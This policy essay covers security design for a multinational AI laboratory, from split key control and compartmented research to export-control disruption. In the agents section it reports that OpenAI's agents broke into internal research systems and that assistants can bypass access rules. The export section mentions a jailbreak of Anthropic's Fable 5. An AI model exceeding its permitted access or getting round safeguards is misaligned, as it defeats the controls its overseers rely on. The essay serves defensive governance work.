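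The scheme is weakest when someone uses the key, because some machine has to combine the shares and whoever controls that machine can keep the key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by leaving the key split while the holders use it, as the American standards agency NIST (2025) explains. The method is still maturing. NIST (2026) issued its first call for such schemes in January and was still hearing preview talks in October. Even a perfect version would protect only the key, because the decrypted weights still have to be on somebody's machines.

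### The host's advantage once the model runs

Ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the six members' approval only controls whether the model starts. After that, a host with enough skill can try to copy the weights from the machines in its building. The risk is greater during training, when the weights are being created and the host has months to copy them before anyone encrypts a finished version. Machines in large clusters also fail constantly, and six governments can't meet each time a replacement needs the key. The laboratory would have to keep the key on site, where the host could try to steal it.

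The internet's root key is a rare example of a key jointly controlled by people from many countries. It is used to authenticate the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, current keyholders come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Zimbabwe, and nobody directly affiliated with the organisations that run the system can be one. Using the key takes at least three of seven smart cards, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). But both sites that hold the key are in the United States, and the cards stay there too. Each representative takes home only the mechanical key to a deposit box (RIPE, 2020).

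Two events in 2020 tested the arrangement. In February a safe failed to open, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours drilling through the lock. In April the pandemic kept the representatives at home, so four of the seven sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles. Seven people carried out the ceremony on site while the representatives took part remotely, according to *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* by ICANN, the body responsible for the key. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, adds that the sites can operate in a disaster without the minimum number of representatives, and that two departing representatives' boxes had previously been drilled open.

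Nobody abused any of this, and ICANN streamed the ceremony to the public, but whoever controlled the building could still bypass the foreign keyholders when necessary. An AI laboratory should therefore keep each share in its member's own country, where the host can't reach it by drilling. Davies also explains that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because the operators can replace a stolen key. Detecting a theft of model weights wouldn't undo the loss, since a laboratory has no equivalent way to replace them.

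### Shut-off switches

Unlike a key share, a shut-off switch lets members stop a model that is already running. However, a host planning a seizure would copy the weights before disconnecting the switch. A better design would use chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission from abroad, so that cutting the connection would shut the model down.

If nine governments each have a switch that can shut down the laboratory, any one of them could use it by mistake or in anger, or a hacker could trigger it. If each switch had an independent 5 percent chance of being triggered in a given year, the laboratory would have a 37 percent chance of at least one shutdown that year.

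Forethought's footnotes describe a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This limits the damage from a false alarm, and the United States might find it easier to accept. But it is a much weaker threat, since a host that owned half the chips could keep using them.

### Making the copy harder to take

Several partial remedies make it harder for the host to copy or keep using the weights while the model runs.

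| Remedy | What it does | Cost in speed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Chips decrypt the weights only for code the members approved | Small | On sale, but weak against a state with physical access |
| Joint guards | Members' own staff watch the machines | None for the model | Available now |
| Model split between sites | No site holds all the layers | About 0.07 seconds per token across the Atlantic | Small experiments |
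| Computing on secret shares | No site ever sees a readable weight | Minutes per token | Research |
| Short-lived permissions | Chips stop unless members renew their approval | Small | Needs chips that resist tampering |

Attested hardware is confidential computing in which the members jointly approve the code, so it is also vulnerable to a host with physical access to the chips. A stronger design seals each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules, though early versions may have to compromise on security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

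The members would then have to trust whoever made the enclosure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that two rival blocs each build a security processor, and that the device lock itself whenever the two disagree. They would also test one in every thousand finished devices at random. If someone slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63 percent. But they note that stealing a model might take only one doctored device, which the test would catch just 0.1 percent of the time. Random testing is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but does little to protect weights. Assigning devices to buyers at random, which they also suggest, would help more, because the cheat couldn't choose where its device went.

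Joint guards are the simplest remedy and probably the best value. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing one person from each major bloc in chip factories at all times, and a laboratory could do the same in its data centre. Foreign guards couldn't fight off the host's police, but they could report that someone had opened a cabinet. The other members could then refuse to renew their permissions that day.

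A seemingly more ambitious approach is to split the model itself. A neural network processes data in layers, so one site can run the first half and send the result to another site, which runs the rest. Neither site can then use the model alone. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues tested how well this protects the part a site does not hold. They trained image-recognition and game-playing models, erased one layer, and measured how much retraining it took to restore the original performance, as a fraction of the original training cost. If the fraction were 5 percent, a site could steal its part of a model that cost $1 billion to train and rebuild the rest for $50 million.

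The difficulty of completing a model depended little on the number of missing weights and much more on their type and position. Members with equal portions might therefore have very unequal protection. Martic and colleagues also found that residual networks, in which layers add corrections to a running result, were easier to complete, and today's language models are built this way. The test is old and used small models, but it gives no reason to think that a missing layer would stop a determined state.

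The delay is also a nuisance. A language model must finish one token before it starts the next, and each token needs a round trip between the sites. Between New York and London, that adds about 70 seconds to a 1,000-token answer and more than 20 minutes to a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. Splitting the weights between sites would also require the network links between enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues forbid at security level 5.

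Secure multiparty computation would give much stronger protection, but it is extremely slow. It splits every weight into shares, much as Shamir's scheme splits a key, and the sites calculate with the shares without reassembling them. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with seven billion weights, needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-word answer would take most of a day, and a frontier model can be more than a hundred times larger. PUMA also assumes that every party follows the protocol, and a host that wants the weights may not.

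Newer hardware has helped, but only with small models. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers with recent Nvidia chips needed three seconds and 37 gigabytes of key material to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a small language model from 2018. Adding members would make it slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, even for tiny neural networks with no network delay between the parties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed shared control of this kind as unsolved, and it remains unsolved for frontier models.

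Short-lived permissions are more practical. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that lock unless they receive new signed rules before the old ones expire, for example after three months. A host that broke the agreement could then run the model only until the next deadline. Three months is a long time to leave a frontier model with a hostile government, so a laboratory might prefer a week. The members would then have to sign 52 times a year. In 2020, by contrast, the managers of the root key signed nine months of material at once because they feared they might not be able to meet again.

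Expiry dates work only on chips that enforce them. If the host has already copied the weights onto ordinary chips, it can keep using them even if the other members refuse to sign.

### When a veto becomes leverage

Any four members who can block the renewal of permissions can also demand something in return for their signatures. They might ask for a larger share of the profits the week before a deadline, when billions of dollars' worth of chips are about to go idle. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group.

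The threat is worst when it comes from a member that has secretly copied the model or found a way around the locks. That member loses nothing in a shutdown and gains a lead over everyone else. So a host that suddenly became relaxed about letting permissions lapse would be worth investigating.

Aarne and Petrie propose making existing rules easier to extend than to change. In their basic design, every major state must approve new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones. The laboratory could similarly require approval from six of nine members to start a new training run and from five to keep existing models running. A few members could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Chips that report which rules they are following would expose most of these extensions, but not those on machines that a member claimed to have lost.

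A fallback would also weaken a member's threat to stop everything. If negotiations failed, the current model could keep answering members' queries while new training stopped. Members would still feel pressure to agree, but none could cut off a hospital or a ministry to win a dispute over money. Some states would object that this takes away too much of their leverage, since the power to stop everything may be the only way a small member can get a fair share of the benefits.

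### Two people or several states

Many organisations already use a two-person rule, which requires two employees to complete a sensitive task together. For instance, the secure room that holds the internet's root key opens only when two designated people are involved. Following the rule takes minutes, and it works well against one careless or corrupt employee, but not against a host government that can give orders to both. Pairing staff from different members makes the rule harder to defeat, because a government would have to recruit or coerce another member's employee.

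Requiring approval from several states protects against one government acting alone, but approval may take weeks. A laboratory should require it only for decisions that are rare or hard to reverse.

| Decision | Who approves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running approved code, replacing a failed machine | Two staff from different members | It happens many times a day |
| Changing the software that releases keys or limits outgoing data | Technical delegates of six states | One bad change could defeat every other protection |
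| Training a more capable model | Six states | The members take on a new level of risk |
| Moving readable weights to a new site, or publishing them | Six states | Nobody can take a copy back |
| Pausing the machines in an emergency | Any one state, or two staff from different members | Waiting could cost more than a false alarm |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar division for a project run by the United States alone. A board of technical experts would approve new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems, while either technical staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. The board could restrain reckless managers, but it would not protect other countries, because its authority would come from the government they were worried about.

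An emergency pause should expire after perhaps three days unless five states vote to extend it. Otherwise a single state could keep the laboratory closed by calling its demands an emergency.

The second row of the table needs the most careful drafting. If delegates had to approve every program that touched the weights, researchers might wait a month to fix a typo and would soon look for ways around the rule. The members should keep the software that guards the weights small and separate, so that experts from six states can read all of it and researchers can change everything else with two signatures.

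## Dividing the research into compartments

Splitting a key among several states can protect a file, but not a method that 300 researchers already know. The laboratory can only limit how many people learn such a method, which it does by dividing the research into compartments, each open only to its own list of authorised people. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but agreed much less about how much lost productivity is worth accepting in return.

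### How a researcher gets access

The basic rule is need-to-know, which means a researcher sees a secret only if her current work requires it, however senior she is. To apply this rule to thousands of files, the laboratory needs software that controls who may open each one.

Role-based access attaches permissions to jobs. Every data engineer can open the data team's files, and someone who changes jobs gets different permissions. RAND's insight scale includes role-based access at level 2. This method becomes clumsy in a shared laboratory, where two data engineers may work for rival members on different projects. With six members, four compartments and five kinds of job, the laboratory might need 120 roles.

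Attribute-based access, which the scale adds at level 3, checks facts about the person, the file and the circumstances whenever someone tries to open a file. One rule can require that the researcher is on the compartment's list, that her project matches the file's, that the laboratory manages her computer and that she is in an approved building. This is more flexible than a list of roles, but it depends on accurate records. If a member recalls a researcher and takes a week to tell the laboratory, she will still have access during that week.

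Temporary privileges expire automatically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend them for administrators of sensitive systems, who would receive short-lived credentials for a stated purpose. A shared laboratory could use the same approach for researchers who need to work briefly in another compartment. Suppose a researcher on loan from a university wants to test a restricted training method on her team's data:

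1. She applies, naming the project, the files, the reason and the time she needs, say ten working days.
2. The compartment's owner asks whether a summary would be enough. It wouldn't, because she has to run the code.
3. The owner and a colleague from a different member approve the request. She learns the compartment's rules and signs its confidentiality agreement.
4. The software adds her to the compartment's list with an end date. She can read and run two folders of code but can't export them.
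5. Whenever she opens a file, the software checks her project, computer and location again and records the access.
6. After the tenth day, her access ends and her working copies expire. If she needs longer, she applies again.

The expiry date stops people from accumulating permissions. If every researcher gained access to one more compartment each year and kept the old permissions, everyone would have access to all four after three years. But expiry can't remove what a researcher remembers, so the owner's question about a summary may be the most useful step in the process.

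### What changes at each insight level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. The table shows what happens to her request at each of the five levels.

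| Level | How the company separates the teams | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief finds on her team's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't | She reads the recipe in the training team's files | The recipe, through her access |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary |
| ISL3 | Named compartments have their own lists, confidentiality agreements and monitoring | An authorised researcher writes the summary, and the software logs the transfer | The summary; requests to many compartments would raise an alert |
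| ISL4 | Each compartment also has its own encryption keys | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | The summary, in a copy that investigators can trace |
| ISL5 | Top compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | An office that can't see the technical content forwards her request, and the answer arrives on a disk under a two-person rule | The summary, with no network link to the other compartment |

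Level 2 depends on managers' judgement, so a manager who likes to be helpful can undo it. At level 3, the company writes down what each compartment contains and gives it a meaningless codeword, such as ALPINE for the training team. A leaked calendar entry then reveals little, as long as the company also keeps the list of codewords secret. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. In a shared laboratory, these agreements would also help a member show a court which secrets a researcher had promised to keep.

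At level 4, an intruder who controls every server in one compartment can't decrypt files in another. The operating system also tracks where information goes, so if Dr Chen copies a paragraph from the summary into her own report, the report inherits the summary's restrictions.

Under Level 5, no one may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Staff can move between them only after a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. A spy who recruits one person therefore learns about one compartment and must recruit someone else to learn about the next. Level 5 also restricts access to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude much of a multinational laboratory's staff.

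Dr Chen receives essentially the same summary at every level from 2 to 5. The higher levels make it harder for her, or for someone using her account, to get anything more. The value of these levels therefore depends on how well the summary hides the recipe. A summary can feasibly hide a recipe with hundreds of settings, but a short insight is much harder to hide. If the secret were "train a smaller model on more data", an honest answer about how much data to collect would reveal most of it.

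### How many people know everything

Suppose six members each send 50 researchers to a laboratory, which divides the 300 equally among four compartments: model design, training data, training methods and running finished models efficiently. Everyone knows all the methods in their own compartment. In one version, ten of the 300 are coordinators with access to all four compartments. Each year, each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking what they know, the same illustrative figure as before.

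| | Open access | Compartments with ten coordinators | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know everything | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| People who know a given method | 300 | 82 or 83 | 75 |
| Yearly chance that a given method leaks | 26 percent | 8 percent | 7 percent |
| Yearly chance of a leak by someone who knows everything | 26 percent | 1 percent | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from creating the compartments. Removing the coordinators barely changes the risk to any one method, though it removes the ten people a spy would most like to recruit. Compartments leave most leakers with much less to reveal, but the chance that at least one of the 300 people leaks something stays at 26 percent in every column.

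These figures are for individuals, but a shared laboratory also has to consider what its members can learn. If each member's staff are spread evenly, every member has 12 or 13 people in each compartment. A member can combine what its researchers know by questioning them when they return home, so even under full separation all six members could know everything.

The laboratory could prevent this by placing each member's staff in only two compartments. There are six ways to choose two compartments from four, so each member can have a different pair, and every compartment then has 25 researchers from each of three members. No member could learn everything without another's help. Some might refuse to pay for research they can see only half of, although they could still use the finished model. The laboratory should also employ the coordinators itself, because if members lent it the ten coordinators,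 every member could have someone who knows everything.

Suppose a project needs results from two compartments. It tests whether a new way of filtering data works with a new training method, and it takes ten rounds of adjustment.

- With open access, a researcher from each team can work side by side. At one day per round, they finish in ten days.
- With coordinators, one of the ten runs the combined test and tells each team what to change without revealing the other's method. At two days per round, this takes 20 days if a coordinator is free. Ten coordinators who each work 220 days a year could handle 110 such projects, or about one for every three researchers.
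- Under full separation, each round requires a written summary, a security review and a delivery by hand. At one week per round, the project takes ten weeks. It may never start, because neither team knows what the other has found.

### The cost to research

The main objection to compartments is that AI research depends on combining ideas. A better training method may work only with a certain model design, and people often discover this by chance in conversation. A group of 300 researchers contains 44,850 possible pairs. Dividing them into four equal, fully separate compartments leaves 11,100 pairs, about a quarter, who can talk freely about their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the level 5 ban on shared staff is particularly hard on AI research.

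Compartments also hide errors. If a new model performs badly, the training team may spend months adjusting its method because it isn't allowed to read the data team's filter, where the fault lies. One compartment may repeat another's failed experiment, because failures are secret too. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues argue in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that openness lets managers find and fix problems early. They would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as a warning sign and possible grounds for ending a research programme.

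A rough calculation shows when the protection is worth this price. Suppose the laboratory is 12 months ahead of a rival, a leak of everything would erase that lead, and a leak from one compartment would cost three months. With open access, the expected loss is 26 percent of 12 months, or about 3.1 months a year. With compartments and ten coordinators, it is

0.01 × 12 + 0.25 × 3 ≈ 0.9 months.

The compartments save about 2.2 months a year, so they are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than about 19 percent. If either the risk of a leak or the length of the lead were halved, the threshold would fall to roughly 10 percent. A laboratory that is only slightly ahead of published research should therefore have few or no compartments.

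### Dividing by sensitivity

Supporters of compartments can reply that the example draws the boundaries in the wrong place. Dividing by topic separates people who need to talk, even when most of what they would discuss is harmless. The laboratory could instead divide by sensitivity, restricting only a few methods and leaving most research open to all staff. If 30 of the 300 researchers needed those methods, the other 270 could work much as they would in an ordinary laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly suggest tighter boundaries around techniques that are unusually easy to transfer or stay valuable for a long time.

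The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses this kind of division in its design for a European "CERN for AI". *CERN for AI*, its first report on the idea, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes two tiers. The lower tier, at RAND's security levels 1 and 2, would contain most of the research, including work with private companies. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold models that exceed agreed risk thresholds, some defensive technologies such as automated cybersecurity, and a unit that collects information about AI threats. If the work became more valuable, the laboratory could raise the upper tier to level 5 or add a third tier.

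Petropoulos and colleagues add tiered membership. Full members would have voting rights and access to upper-tier models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The laboratory's leaders would also assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial period. Lower-tier programmes could be spread across universities and companies in many countries, but upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams, with very little outside collaboration.

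Tiered access is a sensible basis for a shared laboratory, because a country can join without immediately gaining access to the most dangerous work. It also avoids many of the drawbacks of dividing by topic. But it does little to protect full members from one another, since all of them can enter the upper tier. A laboratory whose members are commercial rivals would still need compartments within that tier.

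A programme's sensitivity can also change over the five to seven years it would last. A project that began in the lower tier might produce a powerful training method after researchers at ten universities had already worked on the project. The design includes pre-agreed triggers for tightening security across the institution as AI becomes more capable. The laboratory should also review each programme's tier, perhaps every six months, and let any researcher request an immediate review.

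Juijn and colleagues suggest interpretability as an example of lower-tier work. This classification is reasonable for small or public models, but for the newest models it would conflict with the limits on access to the weights.

### A small integration group

Some restricted methods will still need to be combined, which is the coordinators' job in the example. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a similar role, "systems engineers", inspired by Bell Labs, the American telephone industry's research laboratory. These engineers would follow work across the whole organisation and connect programmes that might otherwise stay separate. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7 to 9 percent of its research budget on such staff in 2017. The same share of 300 researchers would be 21 to 27 people.

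A group of 24 could handle more than twice as many joint projects as ten coordinators, but the yearly chance of a leak by someone who knew everything would rise from 1 percent to 2.4 percent. The systems engineers would also spend much of their time with companies and universities, looking for practical uses of the research, so in a laboratory with secrets, the people who knew the most would meet the most outsiders. Two groups would be safer, one that combines restricted methods inside the laboratory and another that deals with outsiders and knows only the lower tier's work.

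The internal group can also look for hidden errors by rerunning a sample of each compartment's experiments. For a finished model, another compartment can do part of this work without learning any secrets, by testing the model and reporting where it fails. The model's developers then know they have something to look for, although the tests won't explain the failure.

### AI assistants and agents as users

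Researchers increasingly use AI assistants, which answer questions and suggest code, and AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. These programs need credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, to open files. If each of the 300 researchers ran 20 agents, the laboratory would have to control access for 6,000 agents as well as for the researchers.

A coding assistant can accidentally reveal one compartment's contents to people in another. Suppose the laboratory lets the assistant search all its code to improve its suggestions. A researcher on the data team asks for help with a slow program, and the assistant suggests a technique from the training team's restricted files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant has broader permissions than any user, so it effectively bypasses the access rules. They report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly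 worried about this.

The solution depends on how the assistant gets the secret. If it looks up files when someone asks a question, the software can limit each search to files that person may open. If the laboratory trained the assistant on the files, the information is in its weights, and no permission check can reliably filter it out. The laboratory should therefore train a shared assistant only on material that all its users may see, and provide a separate assistant for any compartment that needs one trained on more. Level 4 of RAND's scale also prohibits coding assistants that send information to outside companies.

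Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the researcher who started it, so that the records show who was responsible. It should have access only for the task she gave it, and never more access than she has. If she has temporary access to a second compartment, she should start a separate agent for work there, because a single agent could mix the two compartments' secrets in its notes.

Standards for identifying AI agents and controlling their access are still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project on the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for the American standards agency NIST. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little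 human supervision. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. A shared laboratory that opens in the next year or so will probably have to write its own rules.

Written permissions are not enough, because an agent may not respect them. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents broke into its internal research systems. RAND's scale requires separate keys and networks for each compartment only at the higher levels, but they may be worth having earlier in a laboratory that uses many agents. A member whose secrets leaked through an agent with access to everything might also struggle to convince a court that the laboratory had taken reasonable measures to protect them. Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, advises companies updating their trade secret protections to examine their agents' permissions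 and technical limits.

Agents might eventually make it easier to coordinate research across compartments. An agent could read restricted files from two compartments, test whether their methods work together and return a short answer. The laboratory could then erase the agent's memory, which it can't do with a human coordinator. But while it ran, the agent would have access to as much restricted information as any coordinator, so the laboratory would have to isolate it from every other system and check its answer before releasing it.

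## Handling nationality rules and export law

Export law can bar a laboratory from admitting a researcher to a compartment even when she is on its access list. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even if both people are in the same room. In a laboratory hosted by the United States, a British researcher may therefore need the US government's permission to use a model that her American colleague uses freely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on two of Anthropic's models with almost no warning.

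### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* and *§ 734.14 Reexport* define four kinds of transfer. The examples below assume a laboratory with its main site in California and a smaller one in Paris.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
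|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States by any means | California sends the weights to Paris |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A Korean researcher in California reads the training code |
| Re-export | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | Paris sends the weights on to Tokyo |
| Deemed re-export | Releasing technology or source code abroad to someone from a third country | An Indian researcher in Paris reads the training code |

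A conversation or a site visit can be a release, so the rules apply to methods as well as files. American citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

For everyone else, the country that matters is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. If a researcher was born in China, became a Canadian citizen and then gained permanent residency in Britain, showing her controlled code in California is an export to Britain under the EAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the separate American rules for weapons technology count every citizenship a person has ever held, so under those rules showing her the code would be an export to China, Canada and Britain.

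Many exports need no licence; the requirement depends on the technology, the destination and the user. Research that a laboratory intends to publish is outside the EAR, but this exemption ends once the laboratory decides to keep a result secret. Model weights currently have no entry of their own on the American control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added one, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

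The Paris site can avoid some deemed re-exports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* lets foreign organisations share technology they lawfully hold with many of their own foreign staff. Several of these exemptions cover only regular employees and contract staff who work full time and exclusively for the organisation. A researcher on loan who spends every Friday on her home university's projects might not qualify for these.

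European law depends much more on where the technology goes. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, a laboratory in Paris can show a controlled file to a Chinese colleague in the building without an export licence, but needs one to email the file to a French colleague in Beijing. Putting the file on a shared drive that the colleague can open in Beijing also counts as an export. The regulation restricts technical help to visitors who live outside the EU, but only when the help may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

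British export law also mainly covers transfers abroad. It restricts sharing within Britain when the person sharing the technology knows, or the government has warned, that it may end up in a foreign programme for weapons of mass destruction. Britain checks nationality through its visa system instead. Many foreign researchers need security clearance before they can work in sensitive subjects, though citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt.

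A laboratory hosted in Europe would therefore have fewer problems with its foreign staff. American law would still apply, because the EAR covers American technology even after it leaves the United States, as well as some products that foreigners make with it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to use in defending computer systems.

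On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before the company could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a power to place interim controls on emerging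 technology essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

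Anthropic later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried had produced the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. That is fairly strong evidence that this method added little danger, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. The test doesn't show whether someone could have found a more dangerous method.

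Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

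On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

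By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, and government researchers had tested the safeguards. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal".

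### Was it legal?

No court has decided. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned.

The customer had a good argument, because the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

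The EAR exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likens this to a rival partly reconstructing a model from its answers. It is therefore unconvinced by a reply the department might make, that users can distil a model in this way.

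These arguments are much less useful to a shared laboratory whose researchers work with the weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. Members who only send queries would have a reasonable case against a similar order, but those who fine-tune the model or receive copies would have a weak one. Even a strong case might take months, whereas the June order lasted 18 days.

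### Eight nationalities under one order

Suppose a laboratory has 300 researchers of eight nationalities. It employs most of them in California, but 30 are on loan from a French company and work at the laboratory's Paris site, and 20 are on loan from a Korean institute and work in California. Ten of the laboratory's American employees also work in Paris. The Commerce Department sends the laboratory a letter like the one Anthropic received. Two weeks later, the department exempts the laboratory and its foreign employees, but not its foreign members.

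| Nationality | Researchers | May use the model that night | May use it after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| British | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Canadian | 30 | 10 with green cards | 30 |
| French | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Indian | 30 | 12 with green cards | 30 |
| Chinese | 20 | 8 with green cards | 20 |
| South Korean | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Turkish | 10 | 4 with asylum | 10 |
| **Total** | **300** | **144** | **250** |

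More than half of the researchers lose access that night. The ten Americans in Paris are among them, because the order covers any foreign destination. Lutnick's stated concern was Chinese and Russian intelligence, but the eight Chinese citizens with green cards keep their access and all 40 British researchers lose theirs.

After two weeks, only the 50 people on loan from members are still shut out. An exemption for "employees" doesn't clearly include them, and their own employers are not on the list, so the members who paid for the laboratory are worse off than foreigners it hired directly.

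The order also disrupts the laboratory's internal security. If sensitive tasks require two people from different members, the laboratory may have nobody to pair with the Americans that night. It would then have to stop those tasks or suspend the rule, which would leave the host's citizens alone with the weights. Foreign guards at the data centre could stay if their job didn't give them access to the model. The laboratory should write that restriction into their job description in advance.

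### Preparing before the letter arrives

The laboratory in the example could at least keep the model running for 144 people if it knew who they were. It would need to record each person's citizenships and residencies, the dates they gained them, their immigration status, employer and place of work. Staff should report changes, and someone should check the documents before anyone gets access.

Collecting nationality records can break the law. American employers generally may not treat green-card holders worse than citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a government complaint that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from green-card holders. A small office should therefore hold the records separately from hiring, and enter in the access software only whether a person may use a given model.

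The software must also find indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model. An agent that a French researcher started on Monday could keep using the model for her after the laboratory closes her account on Friday. The laboratory could rehearse a cutoff by limiting access to the host country's citizens and permanent residents for a day and checking which tools still work and which safety tasks stop.

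Licences take longer to arrange. The founders should ask for one that names every member, covers researchers on loan as well as employees, and extends to later versions of the model. They should also ask for a notice period and a quick hearing before the host withdraws the licence. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who recommend negotiating access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense, because a company can't promise that its own government won't intervene. The host would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, so members need a fallback even with a treaty.

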